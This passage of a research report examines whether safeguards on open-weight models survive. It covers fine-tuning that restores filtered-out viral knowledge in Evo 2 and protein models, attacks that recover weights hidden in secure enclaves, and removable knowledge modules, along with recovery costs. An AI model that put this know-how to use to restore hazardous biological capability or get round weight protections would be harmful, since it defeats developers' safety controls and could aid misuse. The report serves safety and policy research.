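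O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable data to be the harder thing to obtain. They think collecting good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, the $50 estimate leaves out most of the cost. But only the first person has to pay for a dataset, since anyone can copy it once somebody publishes it.

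Filtered models could use the missing facts without further training when the prompt supplied them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard alone but easy with a summary of a particular biology paper. The filtered models performed well when given the summaries, because filtering had removed facts but not the general ability to read a passage and use it. Circuit breaking did stop models from using the summaries, which is a good argument for combining it with filtering, but no combination the team tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied facts together.

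This weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right paper can also read it, though the model saves more effort when a task involves combining many papers. O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for the weakness in hosted models. A provider could let everyone use the same filtered model but let only trusted users connect it to a database of sensitive research.

Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for general tendencies. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data, but their models did not reliably resist producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model needs no particular facts to be rude or to agree to a harmful request. Their own evidence is limited because the models were weak for their size and a multiple-choice test measures recall, which is only part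 of what a person would need to do harm.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

In 2025, two teams fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 to test whether this could undo the effects of removing human, animal and plant viruses from its training data.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans and held back 12 others for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy on viruses that infect bacteria. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when it predicts the next letter. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 4.

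| Version of Evo 2 | Median perplexity on the 110 training viruses | Median perplexity on the 12 held-back viruses |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on viruses of bacteria | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The released model's predictions were close to chance, so the filter had worked. Fine-tuning greatly improved predictions for the 110 viruses, but much of that improvement may be memorisation. The improvement for the other 12 viruses was small, and the difference from the control was not statistically significant.

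The second test was to predict which mutations to the spike protein of the virus that causes COVID-19 would help it escape antibodies. None of the three versions had been trained on this virus. Each version's score is the probability that it ranks a mutation that helps the virus escape above one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The released model and the control did no better than guessing. The version fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59, while EVEscape, an existing tool built for this task, scored 0.8.

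Fine-tuning therefore recovered a weak predictive ability that carried over to an unfamiliar virus, but the result was not as good as the specialised tool. The team didn't test whether the model could now design viral genomes, the ability that most concerned Evo 2's developers. They had also shortened the stretch of DNA the model could read at once to save computing, so a team with more computing power might recover more.

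In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) measured how far recovery spreads between related viruses. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on all but one species in a genus, a group of closely related species. Within 50 steps (0.72 hours on one H100 chip), the model predicted the missing species as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. Recovery was much weaker when they held back a whole genus. In one viral family, 1,000 steps reduced perplexity by about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

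Wei and colleagues also tested how well the model ranks mutations by their effect on a virus. The correlation with laboratory results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect ranking, rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 28.9 chip-hours of further training. That is still low, but close to the score of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers did not filter out these viruses. They say the recovered ability is modest and not readily exploitable.

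Their most surprising result needed no fine-tuning. They fitted a simple statistical model to Evo 2's internal activity, using a small sample of laboratory measurements, and got a correlation of 0.159. So the released model already contained some relevant information even though the viruses were left out of its training data, presumably because their biology overlaps with that in the permitted data.

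### Does restoration get harder as models grow?

Neither Evo 2 study could measure how much of the lost capability came back, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. Maiwald and colleagues solved this by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the same protein model at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The filter removed all viral proteins from the training data, and its strictest form also removed their close relatives. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, and barely changed performance on other proteins.

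Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all of the removed capability. The most expensive case, full recovery of sequence prediction in the largest model, took 14 to 24 exaFLOP (an exaFLOP is 10^18 operations), or $47 to $79 to rent the chips. The model became slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but the loss was far smaller than the gain.

Fine-tuning the largest filtered model only on permitted data, in this case laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, improved its predictions for viral mutations enough to close 63% of the original gap. An unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning still performed better.

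The table gives the computation used in each attempt as a share of that used in the original training. The shares for the protein models use the standard estimate of six operations per weight per token. The shares for Evo 2 are rough because they also assume that the 7-billion-weight version trained on about 2.4 trillion letters and that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Filtered model | Result of further training | Cost as a share of original training |
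|---|---|---|
| 6.9-billion-weight language model (O'Brien and colleagues) | Substantial resistance, or recovery only by the end, depending on who describes it | 0.055% |
| Evo 2, 7 billion weights (Wei and colleagues) | Normal prediction of one missing species after training on its relatives | about 0.001% |
| Evo 2, 7 billion weights (Wei and colleagues) | Mutation ranking close to that of an unfiltered protein model | about 0.04% |
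| Protein model, 150 million weights (Maiwald and colleagues) | Full recovery of viral sequence prediction | 0.10–0.16% |
| Protein model, 650 million weights (Maiwald and colleagues) | Full recovery of viral sequence prediction | 0.33–0.37% |
| Protein model, 3 billion weights (Maiwald and colleagues) | Full recovery of viral sequence prediction | 0.25–0.42% |

All of these are far below the 100% that Henderson and colleagues aimed for. The rows measure different abilities, so they don't show that protein models are harder to repair than language models.

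The two studies that varied model size reached opposite results on whether larger models need proportionally more fine-tuning to recover a removed capability. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed fine-tuning equal to a larger share of their original training to recover sequence prediction, because filtering left them further behind, while Rathi and Radford found that they needed a smaller share. This may be partly because Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, which makes any fixed amount of fine-tuning a smaller share, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same amount. In both studies, filtering itself had more effect on larger models.

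The filtered models in these experiments have at most about 7 billion weights, so applying either trend to the largest models is speculative. If recovery took 0.4% of a training run of 10^26 FLOP, it would require about 280,000 chip-hours and cost a little over $1 million at the $4 per chip-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. Most individuals could not afford that, but a government or a well-funded company could.

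Stronger methods may raise the share. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training that actively works against a topic while the model is first learning, and finds that this makes the topic harder to restore. The experiments used medical knowledge and models of up to about 1 billion weights, and *DETER* cautions that the results may not extend to larger models or to hazardous capabilities.

### Public data as the part that repairs the model

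Filtering training data protects an open-weight model only as long as outsiders lack the data that was removed. Viral sequences are mostly public, so for models like Evo 2, anyone can download the lower-tier part that restores the capability, the data itself, for free. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research organisation GovAI, concludes that when the data is public and the weights are open, filtering slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them. It adds that fine-tuning has historically taken time and skill. Coding agents, which can write and run the necessary code, could reduce both.

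CSIS goes further in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, telling policymakers that users can already circumvent the safeguards of advanced biological models. It cites the first Evo model, to which users could return the excluded viral data through fine-tuning. This describes the safeguard fairly, but returning the data does not necessarily give users a dangerous capability, and the Evo 2 experiments recovered only weak predictive abilities.

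The most compute-intensive recovery that Maiwald and colleagues measured used 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the lowest European threshold for treating a modified model as a new one.

For data that is not yet public, the experiments suggest that a list of forbidden species would be too narrow, because Evo 2 quickly learned a missing species from its close relatives. Recovery was much weaker between genera. In the protein models, filtering out some viral families had little effect on performance on the others, which Maiwald and colleagues consider encouraging for data controls. The biosecurity data levels could therefore work better if officials assigned them to whole viral families.

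Such a control would not protect the other two kinds of safeguard. When a developer has only hidden or suppressed a capability, the weights already contain most of what the model would learn from the restricted data, and an outsider can often restore the capability by training on data that no sensible rule would restrict.

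## Can a withheld part of a model be rebuilt from the parts released?

A developer could also publish most of a model's weights and withhold the rest. Outsiders' ability to make up for the missing part depends largely on whether the developer chose what to withhold before or after training. An ordinary model spreads its knowledge across many layers, so removing some weights after training leaves much of that knowledge in the others. Newer methods steer chosen knowledge into a separate part of the model during training. In small models, removing that part works about as well as never training on the data that contains the knowledge.

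### Models that work with layers missing

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer adds a correction to the numbers it receives and passes the sum to the next layer:

output of a layer = input + correction

If a layer makes only a small correction to its input, the next layer would receive nearly the same numbers without it. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues used this fact in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) to shrink open-weight models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights. They deleted the block of consecutive layers whose output differed least from its input and connected the layers on either side. They then "healed" the join by training a low-rank adapter on at most 328 million tokens of web text. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens, so healing one of them took less than 0.02% as many.

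The Llama 2 models could lose 45–55% of their layers before their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, collapsed to the level of guessing. The limit was about 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. Healing the models with a little fine-tuning raised their exam scores only modestly but restored most of their lost ability to predict ordinary text. Reasoning was more fragile, and removing any layers lowered scores on school maths problems. Gromov and colleagues conclude that the early layers probably store much of a model's knowledge, while the later ones matter more for reasoning.

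Layer-pruning studies aim to make models cheaper to run, so they delete the layers whose removal harms performance least. A developer who wanted to withhold a capability would remove the layers it depends on most. But when the missing share is small, the choice of layers may not matter much. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) found that after healing (further training to recover lost performance), models missing a random quarter of their layers performed competitively with models missing a carefully chosen quarter. With half the layers removed, the best selection method scored 42.2% on a normalised scale, compared with 20.5% for random deletion.

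A random gap does less damage to a model than a carefully chosen one could. Gromov and colleagues advise against deleting the final layer, and they expect losing early layers to do more damage than losing late ones. Withholding those layers would probably be more effective, but it would also make the published file nearly useless for harmless purposes until someone repaired it. Neither paper tested how much an outsider could recover if the developer chose the most damaging gap.

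### Weights locked inside a device

Companies that put a proprietary model on a customer's phone also have to withhold part of it from the customer, who has the device in hand. They can use a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a chip that even the phone's operating system can't read. Running a whole model there can make it up to 50 times slower, so several designs keep only part of the model there and run the rest on a faster, unprotected chip.

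In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested five such designs on image classifiers. They assumed an attacker who could see the exposed part, had a public model of the same type, and could query the protected model a limited number of times. The attacker then tried to build a working copy. The table shows the copy's accuracy relative to that of a copy made when the secure area held the entire model, so a perfect defence would score 1.

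| What the secure area held | Accuracy of the copy, relative to full protection |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.28 |
| The last layer | 3.92 |
| The first four layers | 4.03 |
| The 1% of weights with the largest values | 3.91 |
| A random 20% of the layers | 3.76 |
| Only the steps without weights, with disguised weights outside | 4.28 |
| Only the parts trained on private data (TEESlice) | 1.23 |
| The whole model | 1.00 |

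In one case, the model sorted photographs into ten categories. An attacker's copy was right 96% of the time with no protection, 88–94% with the five existing designs, and 20% with full protection. Splitting the model using the existing designs therefore gave the owner very little protection.

Moving more of the model into the secure area helped, but an owner would have to run the attack to find out how much was enough. When the secure area held the deepest layers of one classifier, it had to do 100% of the computation to match full protection on two datasets, and 39% on two others.

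Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to training the model on private data before dividing it, as all five designs do. The training alters every layer, so the exposed layers also contain private information. Their own design, TEESlice, divides the model before training. The owner adds small private slices to a public model, trains only the slices, and keeps all of them in the secure area. With TEESlice, the attacker's copy in the photograph example was right 31% of the time. The protected model lost no accuracy, and the secure area did less than a tenth of the work that the other designs needed for the same protection.

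TEESlice protects the difference between a private model and a public one. This suits a company that has adapted a public model to its own data, but not a developer whose base model is secret, because that developer has no backbone it can safely expose. The experiments used small classifiers, under the assumption that the secure area could not be broken.

Designs for language models mostly disguise the exposed weights. The step that takes the most computation in running a model is multiplying its inputs, X, by a matrix of weights, W. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes how the secure area first turns W into a disguised matrix, W′. The fast chip computes XW′, and the secure area converts the result back into XW. A very simple disguise shuffles the columns of W. The columns of the result come out in the same shuffled order, and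 the secure area restores the original order.

According to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026), a disguise has to prevent an observer from recovering useful weights and also require much less computation than the multiplication it hides. These aims conflict because a disguise that requires little computation has to be mathematically simple, and simple disguises tend to leave patterns. The paper reports using such a pattern to break one recent scheme, ArrowCloak. Zhang and colleagues had earlier recovered 95% of the weights that an older scheme disguised. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports weaknesses in another group of designs, which hide the computation with noise prepared in advance.

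The more cautious option is to expose none of the model. *TZ-LLM* (2025) runs a language model inside the secure area of a phone's processor, so nothing needs to be disguised. However, even when compressed, Llama 3 8B takes up 8 gigabytes of memory, and a phone can't permanently reserve that much for one program. TZ-LLM therefore keeps only some of the weights in secure memory between requests.

### Training knowledge into a removable part

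TEESlice decides where private knowledge will go before training begins. Gradient routing applies the same idea to dangerous knowledge in a language model.

For every training example, an algorithm calculates how to adjust each weight to improve the model's prediction. Training normally applies all of these adjustments, which together are called the gradient. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks or weakens some of them depending on the example, which controls where in the model the learning happens.

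To remove knowledge, they first add extra neurons to some layers and train the model from scratch. Whenever training reaches a flagged word in a text on the unwanted topic, they reduce or reverse the learning in those layers' original neurons, so that most of the learning happens in the extra neurons. They then delete the extra neurons and train the model briefly on permitted text to repair the damage.

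The main attraction of routing is that it can also limit what the rest of the model learns from unlabelled texts. Once the extra neurons can predict the unwanted topic, they also help predict unlabelled texts on it, which leaves fewer errors for the rest of the model to learn from. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They trained a small model on children's stories and treated forests as the unwanted topic. Routing removed more knowledge of forests than data filtering did whenever some of the forest stories lacked labels. However, it also made the model worse on the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text that the researchers routed.

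Another experiment used a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed only 20 words and word fragments related to virology. Deleting the reserved neurons damaged the model's predictions of general text even more than its predictions of virology text. After a little training on general text and two virology documents, perplexity was still about 20% higher on virology text than before the deletion, and about 3% higher on general text. Some loss specific to virology therefore survived, but much of the initial effect was general damage that this brief training reversed. Training on two documents is also a very weak test of what a determined outsider could restore.

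Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It reserves a small part of every layer for the target topic and treats each text according to its label:

- A text on the target topic passes through the whole model, but only the reserved weights learn from it.
- A text that is clearly on another topic passes through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the other weights learn to work without them.
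- An unlabelled text trains the whole model in the usual way.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

To measure how much knowledge leaked into the remaining weights, they compared the result with ordinary models that had seen known amounts of the target text. One test used a model of 64 million weights trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target. The model saw 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After removal, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens:

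965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabeled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Data filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because a model learns normally from every text the filter misses.

The more realistic test removed biology knowledge from a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Masking removed more of it than filtering did at the same level of general performance, though reaching that level took 5–6% more compute. Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on half-biology data until it performed as well on biology as a model with nothing removed.

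| How the researchers removed biology | Biology tokens needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking therefore matched the stricter filter without losing medicine and chemistry. Restoration took about 5% as many tokens as the original training, counting the other half of the mixture, which is a larger share than for any of the filtered biology models discussed earlier. But the filtered Wikipedia models needed nearly the same amount, so masking doesn't explain the difference. More likely, there was more to relearn because biology made up 3.7% of the training text, far more than dangerous material would in a real dataset.

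### Removable modules in larger models

A single removable part gives a developer two versions of a model, one with the restricted knowledge and one without. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several topics at once and to models of up to 5 billion weights. In its method, GRAM, each layer has a large core that is always on and a small module for each restricted topic. During training, a virology text runs through the core and the virology module. The module always learns from the text, but the core does so only some of the time. Letting the core learn from such texts more often improves performance on the topic but leaves more knowledge behind when the developer removes the module.

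The GRAM experiments used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the rarely used programming language Lisp, which stood in for private code. Four modules allow 16 combinations, so a hospital's version could include virology but not cybersecurity. Producing five versions by filtering the training data would take five training runs, while GRAM needs one. In a model with 800 million weights, GRAM removed topics about as well as filtering did. When half of the training data had no labels, GRAM removed them much more effectively than filtering. Without the relevant modules, the GRAM model predicted the removed topics as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through.

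A model can have some ability on a topic even when all data on that topic was removed from its training. In an experiment with children's stories, a model trained with one topic filtered out still predicted stories about that topic as well as an ordinary model 78% of the way through training, because stories on different topics have so much in common. When a GRAM module was removed instead, the figure was 77%. After a short retraining on the missing topic, the figures rose to 87% for filtering and 86% for GRAM, while a model from which the topic had been unlearned after training recovered to 98%.

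The separation was clearer in larger models. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, removal left them further behind on the missing topics, and retraining recovered less. But Roland and colleagues retrained models of every size on half a million tokens, which was 1.3% of the original text on each topic for the model with 800 million weights and about 0.2% for the largest. They acknowledge that some of the apparent gain in resistance therefore comes from a weaker test. Shilov and colleagues fully restored their model's ability in biology with about two thirds as much biology text as it had originally seen, and nobody has reported retraining GRAM on that large a share. It is also unknown whether the separation survives the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

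The module needs protection too, because switching it back on restores the model's knowledge of the topic without any retraining. In the 800-million-weight model, each module has 49 million weights and would fit in a file of about 100 megabytes. A developer that publishes the core and keeps the virology module on its servers must therefore protect a file that is much easier to copy than a whole model.

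In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) publish all of a model's weights and withhold only one arrangement of them. A secret key lists pairs of components in different layers to swap, affecting about 5% of the weights. During training, the model learns to work in both arrangements. The developer then trains only the swapped arrangement on the restricted material, while penalising any change in how the public arrangement behaves.

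A model with 180 million weights recalled all 400 invented biographies in the keyed arrangement and none in the public one. A larger model, with 650 million weights, learned Spanish in the keyed arrangement but did not improve in the public one. El Feghali and colleagues report that the method resists attempts to extract the restricted material by fine-tuning, and that part of the key is not enough to unlock it. The method still seems riskier than removing a module, because everyone who downloads the model also receives the restricted weights, and a key that was leaked or worked out would unlock every copy.

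### When a withheld part stays missing

A withheld part stays missing if the released weights don't duplicate its function, little of its knowledge leaked into them during training, and outsiders can't get a substitute elsewhere. Developers can reduce redundancy and leakage before release, but they have much less control over substitutes.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes an open language model that data owners can contribute to without sharing their data. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that each layer contains several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues first trained a public model of 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens. Each data owner then copies the public model, adds a new expert beside the public one, and trains only that expert and its router entry on 50 billion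 tokens of its own data. Everything else stays frozen, so experts trained separately still work together. The combined model has 37 billion weights.

Removing an expert also removes every weight that learned from its owner's data, so the remaining weights retain nothing from that data. But the remaining model may still have the ability the expert provided. On a test of news writing, the public model scored 76.0 without having trained on the news collection, and the full model scored 80.7. Withholding the news expert could therefore lower the score by only a few points. On maths, the public model scored 8.2 and the full model 48.5, so withholding the maths expert would reduce performance much more.

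An outsider could still replace the withheld expert. Anyone with the public model can train a new expert in the same way, using one-twentieth as many tokens as the public model needed, and attach it through the same feature that lets owners add experts independently. Suitable data is easy to find in this case, since Shi and colleagues assembled their maths collection largely from web pages and existing open datasets.

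Withholding an expert, like withholding data, should work better when the expert's training data is unpublished. The owner must then keep the expert as secure as the data, because the expert can reproduce some of that data. When Shi and colleagues prompted models with the openings of 10,000 maths documents, the maths expert on its own reproduced 1.6% of them nearly word for word, compared with 0.7% for the combined model and 0.1% for a model not trained on the collection.

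## How much capability do adapters, tools and agent software add?

Lower-tier parts can also improve a model that has had nothing removed or withheld. On some benchmarks, tools and agent software have improved a fixed model's performance as much as training it with five to twenty times more compute would have, but on others they have added almost nothing. The gain depends largely on whether the model already has the skill that the part draws on.

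### Gains measured in training compute

Points on different tests aren't comparable, so it is hard to say whether a calculator that adds 10 points in arithmetic matters more than a search engine that adds 5 in history. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared a range of such additions by estimating how much extra training would have produced the same improvement. They call this the compute-equivalent gain:

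compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

C is the compute used to train the model. C′ is the compute needed to train a model that performs equally well without the addition.

Toolformer is a good example. Its makers took a language model with about 6.7 billion weights and fine-tuned it to call a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. It then beat GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, on tests of facts, maths and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that Toolformer took 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train and GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23:

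3.1 × 10^23 ÷ 1.5 × 10^22 ≈ 21

Toolformer did better than GPT-3, which puts its estimated gain at more than 20. On another group of question-answering tests, the gain was more than 7. There was no gain on translation, even though the model had a translation tool. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

The definition assumes that developers train every model efficiently, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 on much less text than later research recommended for its size. A better-trained model might have matched Toolformer with less compute, so the true gain may be below 20.

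| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13 on one question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Database of similar texts | 43 on one dataset, almost none on two others | Under 3.3% | Up to 1.1 times |
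| Prompt to reason step by step | Over 9 on several tests | None | About 10 times |
| Agent software that searches for a solution (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuned copy that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the additions in the survey had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues took these results from other researchers' papers and ran no experiments themselves. They aren't highly confident in any single estimate, but they consider the overall picture informative.

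Compute thresholds miss almost all of this improvement. A model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP is below the European threshold of 10^25 for systemic risk. An addition with a gain of 5 would make it perform one kind of task as well as a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, while adding about 1% to its training compute. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures starting at capability levels below those known to be dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise advises that policy may need to anticipate improvements made after initial training.

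The measure doesn't work for tasks that a model can't attempt at all without the addition. For example, one team connected GPT-4 to the web and to laboratory robots, and the system synthesised several substances. More training on text would not have let GPT-4 handle liquids, so Davidson and colleagues don't give a figure for such cases.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a later estimate, a gain of 10 on certain science and maths tests for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This gain comes from the developer's own training, so outsiders can't simply add it. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel try to predict how the gains will grow, but warn that their forecast involves a lot of guesswork. Other recent studies keep the model fixed, change the software around it and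 report the difference in points.

### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

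The two harnesses differ in what information they retain. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this matters, using a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

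| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning off, 34 points above its best score on the Standard harness. It also cost less to run at every setting. In cases Astra solved under both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

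Each score measures a model and a harness together. The Standard score is lower partly because the model has to reconstruct its thinking from notes. The Provider Adapter score depends on memory features that OpenAI designed and trains its models to use. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models through one minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with its own provider's features. The higher score is closer to what a customer can get, because OpenAI recommends the same two settings to all its API users.

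OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates" the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, people widely compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the new model accounts for most, but not all, of the apparent improvement.

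ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run code. Astra wrote its own tools for each game, including programs that planned routes through a maze and predicted where guards would move. A model that can run code may be able to write the tools it lacks, which limits what restricting tools could achieve.

Harnesses can matter as much in ordinary software work. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results from a test in which models fix real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness built for programming and 34% in a general-purpose one, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% in the same two harnesses. The harnesses differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which feature caused the gap.

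Smaller differences may be partly chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) points out that earlier studies compared harnesses without measuring how much scores vary between identical runs, so gaps of 5 or 7 points are hard to interpret. It also cites a study in which restricting a model's tools changed the cost of the work but not the pass rate. In another study, models fine-tuned with one harness scored up to 29 points lower with a different one. A free harness may therefore help the model it was built for much more than it helps other models.

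*Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models under seven harnesses on 274 tasks, so its results can be used to check whether harnesses matter more for weak models. On a lenient measure of success, weaker models' scores varied more between harnesses (the correlation between a model's average score and this variation was −0.73). When only perfect scores counted, the correlation almost disappeared (+0.16). Ten models are too few to be conclusive, but the difference between the measures suggests that a good harness may help a weak model get closer to a solution more often than it helps it finish.

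### Longer runs on hacking tasks

A harness also limits how long a model can work and how many attempts it gets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested the effect of these limits at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They gave models far more tokens than most tests allow, summarised earlier work when a conversation grew long and let the models submit answers repeatedly.

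Two of the seven tests concerned hacking. One consisted of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find a hidden code in a deliberately vulnerable system. All ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, and three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. A lower token limit would have understated what these models could do, and even these limits were too low to show where most of the models would stop improving.

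The extra budget also helped in some other subjects. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test, but McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of its problems and the gain varied greatly between models. Newer models generally achieved more with large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may underestimate the newest models most.

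Repeated attempts help most when the model learns whether each one succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The hacking tests always included feedback, which reasonably models an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked. But a real target might notice the failed attempts and respond.

Extra budget may help attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), higher spending raised scores on Cybench, another set of capture-the-flag tasks, although the effect varied between models. It did not meaningfully improve scores on BOTS v1, where a model investigates an attack by searching security records. The extra money often paid for more searches after the model had missed the important evidence. This compares only one test of each kind, so it is weak evidence about hacking in general.

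### An image input from one small matrix

A small part can also give a model a new kind of input. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, connected a published image encoder to Vicuna, an open chat model that could read only text. The encoder, from a system called CLIP, turns each patch of a picture into a list of numbers. A matrix, W, converts these lists into the form that Vicuna uses for words:

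input to the text model = W × image features

The encoder produces 1,024 numbers for each patch, and Vicuna uses 5,120 for each token. W therefore has about 5.2 million weights, or 0.04% of Vicuna's 13 billion.

The team first trained only W, on 595,000 captioned images. This took up to 4 hours on eight A100s, an older high-end Nvidia chip. They then trained W and Vicuna's own weights together on 158,000 question-and-answer examples about images, which took up to 10 more hours. The total was at most 112 chip-hours, or about $450 at $4 per chip-hour.

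The result, LLaVA, could hold a conversation about a photograph. On 90 questions about 30 photographs, its score was 85.1% of that achieved by a text-only version of GPT-4 given accurate descriptions of the pictures. GPT-4 also graded the answers and had written LLaVA's question-and-answer training data, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own.

Without the second stage of training, the score was only 21.5%. The matrix let the model take in the picture, but the model needed further training to answer questions about it well. That training changed Vicuna's weights, so someone with access only to a hosted text model could not have done it.

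LLaVA also recognised Elon Musk in photographs, although he did not appear in the training data for either stage. Liu and colleagues suggest that the image encoder's earlier training data may have included him. An official who checked only the data used to join the two models would have missed this ability. LLaVA also made elementary mistakes, such as identifying strawberry-flavoured yogurt in a fridge that contained yogurt and strawberries as separate items.

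Simple connectors soon became common, and *Do we Really Need Visual Instructions?* (2025) describes a slightly larger, two-layer connector as the widely used setting. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats LLaVA as a minimal template for joining an image encoder to a language model. The leading commercial models now accept images without an added connector, so a connector adds the most capability to a model whose developer left out a type of input.

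### Small models that steer a large one

A small model can pass the effects of its fine-tuning to a large one without changing the large model's weights. Before a language model chooses its next token, it gives every possible token a score. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, adjust these scores using a small model before and after fine-tuning:

adjusted score = large model's score + (small tuned model's score − small untuned model's score)

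A standard formula, softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the large model gives "yes" a score of 3 and "no" a score of 2, so the chance of "yes" is 73%. The small model gives them 2 and 1 before fine-tuning, and 0 and 3 afterwards. Fine-tuning therefore lowered "yes" by 2 and raised "no" by 2. Applying these changes to the large model's scores gives 1 for "yes" and 4 for "no", which raises the chance of "no" to 95%.

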